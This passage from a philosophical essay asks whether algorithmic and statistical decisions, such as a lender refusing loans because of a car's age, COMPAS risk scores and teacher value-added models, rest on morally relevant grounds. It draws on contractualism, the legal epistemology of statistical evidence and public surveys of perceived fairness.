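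Vaassen's argument from autonomy has a similar gap. Vaassen imagines that every application for a government job goes through GOV-1, the most reliable selection system available. Even if GOV-1 is unbiased, people can't plan their lives around it when they don't know what it selects for. That is a good argument for publishing the criteria, but it doesn't show that applicants must find them relevant. If a lender put up a sign saying "no cars over twelve years old", applicants could plan around the rule without finding it any more relevant.

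### Rules that people could endorse

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* ties right and wrong to what people can justify to each other. As Rubel, Castro and Pham explain in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (2021), an act is wrong on Scanlon's view if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. You can't reasonably reject a principle just because you dislike it. If it burdens you but every alternative would burden somebody else at least as much, rejecting it probably isn't reasonable.

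In the lender's case, we compare a principle that lets lenders use any accurate predictor with one that makes them ignore the car's age. Suppose ignoring it would cost ten thousand other borrowers $4 a year each in extra interest. Contractualists compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so they would not decide by the total of $40,000 a year, even though it could easily be more than the refused applicants lose. Someone who can't get a loan to fix their heating has a stronger complaint than someone who pays an extra $4, so the applicant could perhaps reasonably reject the principle that allows any accurate predictor.

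The comparison changes if ignoring the car would make the lender stop offering small loans. Other people then couldn't fix their heating, and their complaints would be as serious as the applicant's. It also changes if the loan would be bad for the applicant. About 9 in 100 such borrowers default, and some of them might have been better off if the lender had refused them.

Rubel and colleagues turn this approach into what they call the *Reasonable Endorsement Test*. Their argument is roughly:

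1. People can work out for themselves what matters to them and act on it, and others should respect this ability.
2. Respecting it means treating people only in ways allowed by principles that each of them could reasonably endorse, either because the principles fit their own values or as fair terms of cooperation.
3. People subject to some automated systems couldn't reasonably endorse them.
4. Therefore using those systems on them is wrong.

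They judge a system by its *reliability*, people's *responsibility* for what it measures, the *stakes*, and its *relative burden*, meaning how it distributes harm between groups. Their main example is IMPACT, which Washington, DC introduced to find ineffective teachers. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% in 2010 and 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from a value-added model, a statistical method meant to isolate the teacher's contribution to pupils' test results.

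Rubel and colleagues think teachers could reasonably endorse dismissal for bad teaching, but not this way of identifying it. The American Statistical Association warned that most studies attribute only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers, and that value-added scores have large standard errors. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of pupils came from low-income families, and many had problems at home that no teacher could fix. The scores could end a career, and they probably did more harm to minority teachers, who tended to work in the poorest areas. One fourth-grade teacher did so well in classroom observations that evaluators asked to film her as an example to others, yet her value-added score pulled her overall result down to average.

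Under this test, what someone is responsible for depends partly on what is fair to expect of them. A teacher could raise test scores by buying everyone snacks or repairing the air conditioning, but a school shouldn't mark teachers down for not doing so. Rubel and colleagues say they can't give a general account of what is reasonable to ask, because it varies so much between settings.

Two teachers in Tennessee had a simpler complaint. The state didn't test the subjects they taught, so its system scored them on the whole school's results in other subjects. One lost a bonus and the other lost the chance to be considered for tenure. How well somebody else taught mathematics was clearly irrelevant to either decision.

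Under this test, whether a factor is acceptable can also depend on the decision being made. The questionnaire for COMPAS, the tool that classed Loomis as high-risk, asks whether a defendant's parents separated and whether they had drug or alcohol problems. Rubel and colleagues think a defendant could more plausibly endorse the use of these factors when officials are choosing treatment or supervision, as the developers intended, than when a judge is choosing a sentence.

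Our lender would do quite well on reliability, since we assumed that its estimates are accurate. The stakes are moderate for one small loan, but higher if other lenders use the same rule. Applicants are only partly responsible for driving old cars. The lender's main problem is relative burden. We assumed that its rule has no disparate impact on a protected group, but Rubel and colleagues also count harm that adds to an existing social disadvantage, including low socioeconomic position. Refusing people loans because they drive old cars probably adds to that disadvantage.

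However, the test doesn't specify how much each consideration matters, so a defender of the lender could accept all of this and still think the reliable estimates justify the refusal. It also leaves out moral relevance. A reliable system that judged borrowers by their shoelaces would do rather well on the test, since anyone can change their laces, unless we add that it isn't reasonable to ask borrowers to do so. A critic could object that the result depends almost entirely on what counts as "reasonable". That seems largely right, although the test does identify which facts the two sides should be arguing about.

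### Whose judgment of relevance?

Requiring a lender to use only factors that the applicant actually recognizes as relevant would give each applicant a veto, even over missed payments, though asking them might seem the most respectful policy. Suppose 95% of applicants agree that missed payments are relevant. The other 5% probably include many people who have missed payments, and the lender would have to ignore the evidence it most needs about them. Two people with identical records could also get different answers because one was more candid. The veto would most benefit applicants willing to use it dishonestly, and they would still have it even if the lender explained the factor first.

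Another possibility is to let experts decide which factors are relevant. Even philosophers who think reliability is enough may want this. Buijsman discusses an account of reliability by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma that covers expert knowledge as well as test results. On their account, a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well on a technical test, because experts don't regard facial structure as a reliable indicator of criminality. This excludes some strange factors, but only because experts doubt that they predict the outcome. A credit expert could confirm that owning an old car predicts default, but would have no special authority on whether it is fair to use that factor.

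In political philosophy, *public reason* is an attempt to find grounds that don't depend on any one group's outlook. John Rawls gave the best-known version. He argued that because people in a free society disagree about religion and how to live, those who hold power over them should justify its use with considerations that all reasonable citizens could accept. By "reasonable" he meant willing to follow fair terms of cooperation as long as others do too. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), the computer scientist Reuben Binns argued that decision-makers who must justify the outputs of their algorithmic systems should appeal to principles of this kind.

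On this view a lender couldn't defend its rule by saying that people of good character replace their cars, because many reasonable people reject that ideal. But it could say that defaults raise the price of loans for everyone, which people can accept as relevant whatever they think of cars. Public reason would therefore rule out some defences of the lender's rule about cars, but not necessarily the rule itself.

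It is also unclear whether private lenders have to meet this standard. Rawls was concerned with the basic structure of society, and one lender among many is a small part of that. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose view Buijsman describes, thinks AI systems create and intensify relations of power, and that this power needs procedural legitimacy even when it leads to good outcomes. His argument is more convincing for a system that most lenders share than for one shop's rule about cars.

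The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced a similar problem with health insurers in the 1990s. Insurers had to refuse some treatments, and patients disagreed about which refusals were fair. Daniels and Sabin doubted that people would ever agree on principles detailed enough to settle such cases, so they proposed a fair process instead, called *accountability for reasonableness*. It requires insurers to publish their decisions and reasons, give patients a way to appeal, revise decisions in light of new evidence, and accept some form of enforcement. Under its relevance condition, fair-minded people, meaning those who want terms of cooperation that they can justify to each other, must be able to accept the insurers' reasons as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources.

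For example, an insurer might refuse an expensive drug because trials show that it hardly helps. A patient could disagree with the decision and still accept that the drug's effectiveness is relevant. But the patient couldn't be expected to accept a refusal on the ground that they worked for one of the insurer's less important clients.

One common criticism of the relevance condition is that it allows too many grounds and doesn't rank them. Cost, need, age and the chance of recovery could all count as relevant, so an insurer could reach almost any decision by stressing the ones it preferred. Another criticism is that somebody has to decide who is fair-minded. If the insurer decides, it may count mainly people who agree with it, and may exclude patients with unusual religious or moral views. Appeals and outside enforcement help with this, but they don't establish how the grounds should be ranked.

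A lender could use the same process by asking a panel to review its factors. The panel would need to include both people who drive old cars and people who would pay more interest if the lender ignored a car's age. If the lender showed that repair bills lead to defaults, and that it had no other good way to identify the borrowers at risk, the panel might reasonably approve car age as a factor. Our applicant might read the panel's report, follow every step and still think the decision was wrong.

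In that case reasonable acceptance would permit a ground that the actual person rejects, even after an explanation. A contractualist can defend this by treating the imagined agreement as a way to check whether the lender's reasons take the applicant's interests seriously enough. Someone might object that people aren't bound by agreements they would have made but didn't, but the check isn't meant to bind the applicant. A lender that passes it still shouldn't tell applicants that they have accepted its grounds, because some of them haven't.

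### Why a lender might owe nothing more

Many lenders would say they don't owe applicants decisions on grounds the applicants could accept. An applicant who dislikes their criteria can go elsewhere, and one who applies anyway has agreed to let the lender assess them. On this view, freedom of contract lets lenders choose their own criteria, except in cases of discrimination or fraud.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) explains why consent often can't make automated systems legitimate. Consent has to be informed, but people may not know that a firm is using an automated system or understand how it works. Consent also has to be voluntary, and it isn't if only one provider offers something a person can't reasonably go without. Poor and marginalised people are more likely to be in this position, so if the legitimacy of these systems depended on consent, they would face illegitimate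 ones most often.

This reply is much weaker where there are many lenders with published and varied criteria, because an applicant rejected by one can get the same loan from another with little delay. Creel and Hellman largely agree with defenders of freedom of contract here, and it seems right that one eccentric lender owes people less than a whole industry does. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, think that even a consent-based view requires firms to explain decisions afterwards, though this duty doesn't require them to choose better grounds.

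The lender can also repeat its original reply, that a true prediction for a legitimate goal is reason enough. It could add that if it ignores the car, it may refuse some people who would have repaid. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* makes a related recommendation. Because it may be difficult or impossible to get the reasons people want out of automated systems, it recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

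Buijsman compares this kind of view to Rawls's *imperfect procedural justice*, on which a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough. A criminal trial is the usual example. But Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, think a defendant should have the chance to speak and present evidence even when the court doesn't need it to reach the right verdict. Most people would probably agree and object to a court that convicted people from their records alone, however accurate it was. A refused loan is much less serious than a conviction, so the lender may owe the applicant less, but it is hard to see why the duty would disappear.

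A lender can't appeal to accuracy to justify using an applicant's car if asking about savings would predict default just as well. Creel and Hellman don't think the lender owes anyone a decision on relevant grounds, but even they would have it vary its models when it would lose little or nothing by doing so.

If nothing else predicts as well as the car, the applicant may have to concede that it is useful evidence about borrowers in general. The applicant could still object that the 9% comes from what other people did with their loans, and that they themselves have never missed a payment.

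## Is it wrong to judge a person by statistics?

Courts seem to share the applicant's unease about being judged by what other people did. They are often unwilling to hold someone liable on statistics alone, even when the statistics make liability more likely than not, and philosophers have been trying to explain why for almost fifty years. If one of their explanations is right and also applies to loans, the applicant may have reason to object even to a perfectly accurate estimate.

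### The rodeo

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence. They sue A for the price of admission. Civil courts usually find for the claimant if the claim is more likely than not, and the probability that A didn't pay is:

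(1,000 − 499) / 1,000 = 0.501

So it looks as if the organisers should win. Cohen thought this would be plainly unjust, since both sides agree there is a 0.499 chance that A paid. The organisers could also sue everyone else in the stadium on the same evidence. If admission cost $10, they would be owed $5,010 but could collect $10,000, including $4,990 from people who had already paid.

Cohen blamed the idea that a court should measure the strength of a case by its mathematical probability. The probabilities of a claim and its denial always add up to 1, so the court in effect divides a fixed amount of merit between the two sides, and a side with 0.501 wins against a side with 0.499. Cohen preferred a measure by which both sides can have a weak case. The organisers have no evidence about A in particular, so they could then lose even though A has no evidence either.

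A verdict based on statistics like these seems wrong even when the margin is wide. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) change the numbers so that only ten of the thousand spectators bought tickets. The probability that a given spectator got in without paying is now 0.99, but few people would mind a conviction based on a video recording that was no more reliable. They also compare two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the local buses. Courts will normally accept the witness's testimony but not the market share.

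*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) points out that real litigation starts with a particular act, and the question is whether the defendant did it, whereas the rodeo organisers start with A and allege that A got in somehow, without specifying when or where. This oddity might explain some of our discomfort, but it can't explain all of it, because the bus lawsuit does start with a particular accident.

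### Evidence about this spectator

Lawyers often say that such cases lack "individualized" evidence. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) tried to work out what that means. In her main example, a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but Red Cab runs six of the ten cabs in town that night, so the probability that the cab is theirs is 0.6.

Thomson suggests that individualized evidence has an appropriate causal connection with the fact it supports. The fact may have caused the evidence, as when a witness says the cab looked red because it was red. The evidence may have helped to cause the fact, as it would if Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening. Or a common cause may explain both, as when a red cab with a drunk driver hits a parked car four blocks further on. Red Cab's share of the cabs has none of these connections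 with the accident.

The same goes for the rodeo. The headcount didn't make A climb the fence, and A's climbing it would hardly have changed the headcount. If someone had found A's torn jacket on the fence, the organisers would have had individualized evidence.

Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. Suppose someone claims that an employer rejected them because of their race, and shows that the racial makeup of its workforce is very different from that of the local population. These figures suggest that the employer intends to discriminate. That intention would explain both the figures and the rejection, so Thomson counts the figures as individualized evidence.

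It is harder to say why the causal connection should matter. It doesn't always make the evidence more reliable, and Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses can be worse than statistics. Her answer begins with a lottery. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets, so he is entitled to think it 95% likely that Bert will lose. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred didn't know that he would, because Alfred was right only by luck. If Alfred had instead learned that the ticket seller had torn up Bert's stubs before the draw, he plausibly would have known, because tearing them up guaranteed that Bert would lose.

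Jurors do more than express an opinion when they return a verdict, because they know that others will act on it and impose a penalty. Thomson thinks that people who feel the need for individualized evidence believe it is unjust for jurors to do this if the verdict would be true only by luck. In a civil case, the jury needn't be certain that its evidence guarantees the defendant's guilt, but it must think it more likely than not that it does. The court in the rodeo case has no reason to think that any of its evidence guarantees A's guilt.

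Thomson says only that she has considerable sympathy with this view, and it has a drawback. A court that accepts weak testimony but rejects stronger statistical evidence will make more mistakes, and the people harmed may not be consoled to hear that the evidence had the right causal history.

### Would the evidence have been different?

Enoch and colleagues reject Thomson's causal theory of knowledge, but they also start with lotteries. Their explanation relies on a condition called *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. Suppose you believe your lottery ticket lost. If your only reason is that the odds were a million to one, your belief isn't sensitive, because you would have held it even if the ticket had won. It is sensitive if you checked the numbers in a newspaper, because the newspaper would have printed your numbers if you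 had won, and you probably wouldn't have believed you lost.

Suppose A had paid in the version of the rodeo with ten paying spectators. There would have been at most eleven payers, and a court relying on the headcount would still have found against A. Its finding is therefore insensitive to whether A paid, unlike a finding based on a decent witness or video.

Cohen's own numbers pose a slight problem for this account. If A was one of the non-payers but had paid instead, and everyone else had behaved the same way, 500 of the 1,000 spectators would have paid. The probability that A hadn't paid would then have been exactly 0.5, which isn't more likely than not, so A would have won. The verdict against A is therefore sensitive with 499 payers, but it wouldn't be with 498. It is hard to believe that this difference makes one verdict fairer than the other. Still, Enoch and colleagues claim only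 that sensitivity, or something close to it, works in enough central cases, so the problem doesn't refute their account.

They are more worried about why a court should care. They ask you to choose between two criminal justice systems for your children to live under. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other ignores sensitivity but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. A later paper from the same group, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, develops this charge of "knowledge-fetishism". Michael Pardo thinks courts should care instead about *safety*, which roughly means that the court couldn't easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) reply that they doubt safety's value here, and they remain sceptical about letting epistemology decide legal policy.

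Their own justification for the courts' caution is about incentives, adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. Suppose someone outside the stadium is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and the court relies on headcounts, this person will lose in court whether they pay or not, so they might as well save the money. Evidence that depends on what they do, such as a video of the fence, gives them a reason to pay. DNA evidence also depends on what a person does, since an innocent person's DNA probably wouldn't have been at the scene. That may be why it seems acceptable despite the statistics involved.

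I find this a better explanation of what courts should do than of why the verdict against A seems unfair to A.

Refusing to rely on statistics can also be unfair to someone else. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, considers cases in which one of several parties must have caused a harm but nothing shows which. If several companies sold the same dangerous drug, a patient may never find out who made the pills they took. A court that insists on individualized evidence will award the patient nothing, even if every company was negligent. Ross thinks courts should sometimes avoid this by assigning liability on statistics alone.

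### Knowing what is probable

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. She thinks this can hold even in a civil case, where the claim need only be more likely than not, because we can know that something is probable. A doctor, for example, might know that a treatment will probably work without knowing that it will. So to find against A, the court must know that A probably didn't pay.

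Moss argues that the court can do the arithmetic and still not know that A probably didn't pay. In her view, knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives, and morality affects which alternatives are relevant. When we form beliefs about a person, she thinks, we should often keep in mind that they might be an exception to the statistics, which she calls the *rule of consideration*. The headcount doesn't rule out that A is an exception, so once the court takes that possibility seriously, it no longer knows that A probably didn't pay.

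This gives the right result in the rodeo case, including the version with 0.99, but it relies heavily on the rule. Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's account can't do without the rule and should be rejected. One difficulty is that witnesses are fallible too. If a court should bear in mind that A may be an exception among spectators, perhaps it should also bear in mind that the witness may be wrong this time. Moss needs a reason to treat the two possibilities differently, and a reason that mentioned causes or sensitivity would take us back to the earlier accounts.

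### "Don't judge me by my group"

Most people who object to statistical judgements do so because they want to be treated as individuals, not because they have a theory of knowledge in mind. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, gives the example of an employer who hesitates to promote women because more women than men leave senior careers for family reasons. An ambitious woman who has never considered leaving might ask the employer not to judge her by her group.

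The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied to this kind of complaint in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all judgement relies on generalizations, including the judgements we think of as individual. Our applicant wants the lender to look at their own record instead of at other people with old cars. But a clean payment record is a good sign only because other people with clean records usually repaid, so the 5% is based on what other people did just as much as the 9% is.

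Thomson considered a version of this argument. She was willing to grant that our evidence for causal claims is ultimately statistical, but she thought that evidence causally connected with the fact still differs from evidence that isn't. That seems right. Still, Schauer's reply shows that the applicant can't be asking the lender to stop generalizing, because then the lender could never assess anyone.

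The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) suggested another reading of the demand, on which you treat someone as an individual if you take into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. An employer who has an applicant's work history but looks only at their sex fails to do this. Hinsch similarly thinks that statistical discrimination usually goes wrong because people use too little information, rather than because of the reasoning itself.

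On this account, a lender that ignored the car's age would be treating the applicant *less* as an individual, because the age is relevant to default and the lender already has it. The account also supports asking about savings, which in the earlier example would split the owners of old cars into a group with a 3% risk and a group with a 13% risk. Many applicants would be glad of the chance to show which group they were in. But the same reasoning could justify asking for their shopping receipts and text messages if the lender could get them easily enough, which few people who ask to be treated as individuals have in mind.

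The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson ties the demand to autonomy. Treating people as individuals, according to Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, doesn't mean avoiding generalizations. It means respecting a morally important property that people have, which is roughly that they shape their own lives through their choices. Eidelson's account has two parts:

- We should give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has used their autonomy, if it is relevant and reasonably available.
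- When we predict what they will choose, we shouldn't do it in a way that belittles their ability to choose otherwise.

Suppose a lender refused everyone from one street without reading their applications. It would ignore years of their choices about work and money that bear directly on whether they will repay. Eidelson would object to this even if living on that street predicted default fairly well.

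The account doesn't forbid inferences from group membership. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that even racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them, presumably because we may misread what someone has done with their life if we ignore the obstacles they faced. US law draws the line differently. In *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, Shin (2016) traces part of the legal requirement of individual treatment to respect for autonomy, but describes the requirement as a rule against inferences from membership in protected groups, which don't include owners of old cars.

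The car-age lender also does fairly well on Eidelson's account. It counts the applicant's payment history and six years at one address, which is largely why the estimate is 9% and not much higher. The applicant could argue that a perfect record deserves more weight. But the record already gets as much weight as the data support, so this argument works only if "reasonable weight" means something other than predictive weight, and Eidelson doesn't say how much weight that would be.

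### Can an accurate belief wrong someone?

So far the complaint has been about what courts and lenders do. Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong a person by itself, and they call this *doxastic wronging*. In an example from Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months resists the wine at a reception, but a guest spills some on the alcoholic's sleeve. At home, their spouse smells the wine and concludes that they have been drinking. The spouse has good evidence and hasn't yet said or done anything, but many people would feel that the alcoholic is owed an apology.

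Basu and Schroeder disagree about whether a true belief can wrong someone. Basu discusses a waiter who knows that black customers tip less on average, predicts that a particular black customer will leave a small tip, and turns out to be right. She thinks the waiter wrongs the customer anyway. Schroeder holds that a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and diminishes them. On his view, the spouse wrongs the alcoholic, but the waiter's correct prediction doesn't wrong the customer.

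A related idea is *moral encroachment*, the view that what is morally at stake in a belief affects how much evidence we need to justify it. In the standard example, a real incident from 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at his club in Washington when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the other black men at the club were staff, so her belief was statistically likely to be true. Defenders of moral encroachment say that she still wasn't justified in believing he was an attendant, because such a mistake is demeaning and black people already suffer it too often.

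Renée Jorgensen develops this idea by distinguishing acceptance from confidence. Accepting that someone is an attendant means treating the question as settled, and you can think it very likely without doing that. Jorgensen argues that the harm done by errors based on racial generalizations can make it unjustified to accept a conclusion about someone on that basis, even if high confidence is reasonable.

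Critics answer that beliefs should depend only on evidence. Enoch and Spectre deny that doxastic wronging exists. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues that we can criticise the bad beliefs in these examples on ordinary grounds. The woman at the club had other evidence to consider, such as the uniforms that the attendants wore and Franklin didn't. She also acted rudely, and we can object to that without objecting to her estimate of the odds. If the evidence does support a belief, it is hard to see what we are asking the believer to do except deceive themselves.

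The critics seem right to me when the belief is only an estimate. If 9 in 100 such borrowers default, it is hard to say what else the lender should think, and its estimate isn't false, so it wouldn't meet Schroeder's condition either. But the lender could still be at fault. Its software might label everyone with an estimate above 6% a "bad risk", and staff who see only that label may come to think of the applicant as someone who doesn't pay their debts. That belief diminishes the applicant, and it is false for 91 in 100 of these applicants.

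### From verdicts to forecasts

A court that finds against A declares that A didn't pay. The lender makes no such declaration about the applicant, whom it expects to repay. It refuses because a default would cost it much more than it earns from a good loan. Suppose it makes $120 when a borrower repays and loses $1,880 when one defaults. If *p* is the risk of default, it breaks even when:

(1 − *p*) × $120 = *p* × $1,880

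This gives a cut-off of *p* = 6%. The lender can expect to make $20 on an applicant with a 5% risk and lose $60 on one with a 9% risk.

This makes the analogy with the rodeo much weaker. Thomson argued that a jury shouldn't vouch for something that would be true only by luck, but the lender isn't vouching for anything. Even if we applied her causal requirement, the car would probably meet it. If repair bills push people into default, the car is like the drunken party. If low savings explain both the old car and the default, they are like the drunkenness that would explain both Mrs Smith's accident and the cab's crash four blocks further on. Thomson's requirement is looser than the strict causal test for relevance, which the car failed when it was only a sign of low savings.

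Enoch and colleagues suggest that using statistics to make some decisions about allocating resources isn't even initially suspect. They are less sure about blame and resentment, where it may matter whether we know what someone did. Their argument about incentives does carry over in part. Refusing loans to people who have missed payments gives borrowers a reason to pay on time, but refusing people with old cars gives them a reason to buy a newer car, possibly on credit, which could make default more likely.

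Predicting job performance seems to fall in between. An employer who estimates that an applicant has a 30% chance of leaving within a year is making a bet, as the lender is. But how well someone works depends a lot on their own effort, and an employer who rejects them as "lazy" because similar people were lazy is judging their character. Eidelson's concern for autonomy applies more naturally here than to a loan default caused by a broken gearbox.

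Some predictions are very close to accusations. If a benefits agency stops someone's payments because a model predicts they are probably committing fraud, the arguments about verdicts based on statistics apply almost unchanged. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of predicted reoffending punishes someone partly for what similar people went on to do. Calling the output a "risk score" does little to weaken the objection in either case.

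### An equal chance of being wrong

Hinsch accepts that people have a claim to fair treatment by predictive models but doesn't think this means they must be judged on what causes the outcome. When people make decisions, Hinsch says, criteria must have *substantive* relevance, which means they contribute to the outcome, as education or experience does in hiring. When models make decisions, relevance is statistical, so a trait like gender may count if it predicts performance, even if it doesn't affect it.

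Hinsch allows this on the ground that a disadvantage is wrong if it burdens the person unreasonably, not because of the trait that triggers it. A burden can be unreasonable because the model exposes the person to too high a risk of error, or to a higher risk than other groups face. A fair procedure therefore requires *equal predictive values*: among the people a model classes as bad risks, the share who really are bad risks should be about the same in each group, and likewise for those it classes as good risks.

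Here is an illustration with two groups of loan applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 400 | 200 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 200 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Accepted applicants who default | 30 of 600 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 200 of 770 (26%) | 100 of 860 (12%) |

The predictive values are equal, so the procedure is fair in Hinsch's sense, but a good borrower in group A is more than twice as likely to be turned away. Computer scientists have shown that the predictive values and the rates at which good borrowers are turned away generally can't both be equal when the groups have different default rates, as they do here (23% and 14%). Many of them conclude that fairness has several valid standards that conflict. Hinsch thinks accepting this would let firms pick whichever standard suited them, and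 that only the predictive values measure whether the procedure itself is fair.

Someone in group A who knows they would repay might prefer the other measure. Hinsch considers an airline passenger in the same position, who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The security staff don't know this, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what the passenger knows rather than on what they have reason to believe. In lending, the bank may even be better than the applicant at predicting whether the applicant will repay. This is a fair point about defaults caused by bad luck, but it is less convincing about someone who knows they would sell their furniture before missing a payment.

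The car-age lender would pass the test of equal predictive values if its estimates were equally accurate for every group. But Hinsch also requires the risk of error to be reasonable in itself, and about 91 of every 100 applicants refused at a 9% risk would have repaid. The lender can say that it never classed them as defaulters and judged only that loans to them would lose money on average. Whether that answer is good enough depends on how much the refusal harms them.

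Hinsch treats such burdens as a matter of distributive justice. A low credit score caused by frequent moves may do far more damage to someone on a low income than to a well-paid professional, even if the score is equally accurate for both. Hinsch therefore wants decision-makers to consider the burden on the worst-off people, not just the average burden. An old car is more likely to count against people with little money, which is probably the applicant's best argument on Hinsch's view. But that argument would apply equally to a factor everyone considered relevant, so it doesn't explain what the car has to do with the loan. Hinsch also doesn't think philosophers can say how large a burden is too large, and leaves that to informed common sense and, in the end, a fair political process.

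## Which grounds do people accept as relevant?

Hinsch leaves the hardest judgements about fairness to informed common sense, so it helps to know what people consider fair. Researchers have asked several thousand people which facts a lender, an insurer or a judge may fairly consider. Respondents agree about a few factors and disagree about many others, and most seem to think that predictive power alone doesn't make a factor fair to use.

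Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,095 US adults about a car insurer that wanted to predict who would file claims and a lender that wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time. Both companies planned to charge risky customers more or turn them away. Respondents rated 16 types of data for each company on a five-point scale from "very unfair" to "very fair". Kiviat told all of them that, according to the company's statistical analysis, every type helped predict the outcome.

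Respondents did not accept information as fair to use just because it was predictive, or they would have accepted nearly all of it. While 75% thought it somewhat or very fair for the insurer to consider speeding tickets, only 33% thought so for the lender. For credit reports and scores, the figures were 36% for the insurer and 68% for the lender. Williams would probably have agreed with this distinction, since he thought that the relevant reasons depend on what is being distributed.

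About three-quarters of respondents accepted the insurer's use of accident history and the lender's use of rent payments. A similar share thought it unfair for the insurer to consider grocery purchases or for the lender to consider race. Grocery purchases, web browsing and social media activity ranked at the bottom for both the insurer and the lender, close to race and sex. People choose their groceries but not their race, so respondents can't have been relying mainly on the control test.

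Kiviat asked about the number of addresses a person had had in five years, though not about the age of a car. Kiviat found that 36% called it fair for a lender to use the number of addresses and 37% called it unfair. The car-age lender also considers how long applicants have lived at one address, so the six years that count in our applicant's favour may be as contentious as some of the stranger factors.

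### The night shift

Kiviat also asked respondents to explain some of their ratings. The most common reason they gave for calling a factor fair was that it was related to what the company wanted to predict. A few pointed to the statistics, but far more worked out for themselves why the factor would matter.

Some respondents reasoned from similar behaviour, saying that someone who pays the cable bill late will probably pay a loan late too. Others reasoned from character. They thought that a person who is responsible with credit would also be a responsible driver, and that a person who keeps moving house would be unstable and a poor risk. Respondents relied more on character when the factor was further from the outcome. To connect a speeding ticket to an unpaid loan, you more or less have to believe that some people are reckless about everything, which you don't need to believe to connect one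 unpaid bill to another.

Respondents who called a factor unfair sometimes denied that it had any link to driving. One said that missing a credit card payment had no effect on how safely they drove. More often, they complained that the factor lumped together people who deserved different treatment. A person may move because of an eviction, but also for a better job, college or a military posting. One respondent wrote that a person who drives late at night "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer", and that the insurer shouldn't judge both on the same criteria.

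This complaint may explain why half of the respondents thought it fair for an insurer to track how sharply people brake, accelerate and turn, but only about 30% accepted tracking the time of day they drive, even though the same device collects both. Hard braking usually looks like bad driving, whereas people drive at 3 a.m. for many reasons. Many respondents also mentioned circumstances outside a person's control, such as medical bills that lower a credit score or an ex-spouse who delays childcare payments.

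Kiviat thinks these people object to badly drawn groups, not to group averages as such. That position is more defensible than the one Schauer attacked, because a lender could meet the objection and still generalize. But it is hard to apply consistently. Late rent also groups people who fell ill with people who spent the money on something else, yet three-quarters of respondents accepted it. Kiviat's explanation is that people roughly agree on what late rent means but disagree about what moving house means. If that is right, a factor can seem fair because people don't think of the exceptions.

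The car's age would probably do badly by this standard, since it treats thrifty owners the same as broke ones. The repair-bill explanation might help the lender, since it gives respondents a connection they can understand. It wouldn't help with someone who has the savings to pay for repairs.

### Eight properties of a factor

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much each consideration matters. They surveyed 576 people in the US, 196 of them experienced workers on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel that roughly matched the US population. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten factors from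 the COMPAS questionnaire, which were presented with sample questions.

Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's own criminal history. They agreed much less about the other eight factors. For personality, 46% said its use was fair and 44% said it was unfair; the sample question was whether the defendant could "sweet talk" people. Majorities thought it unfair to use five of the ten factors, including the criminal history of friends and family (67%) and education and behaviour at school (71%). None of the ten was race or sex, so a ban on using protected traits would have allowed all of them.

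Respondents also rated each factor on eight properties, again on seven-point scales. The researchers then estimated how each extra point on a property changed the odds that someone would call the factor fair, holding the other ratings constant.

| Property | Statement respondents rated, in brief | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The factor is relevant to this decision | 2.47 |
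| Causes outcome | It can cause the person to breach bail | 1.29 |
| Reliability | Courts can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| Volitionality | The person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| Privacy | It is private | 0.95 |
| Vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Causes disparity | Using it can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |

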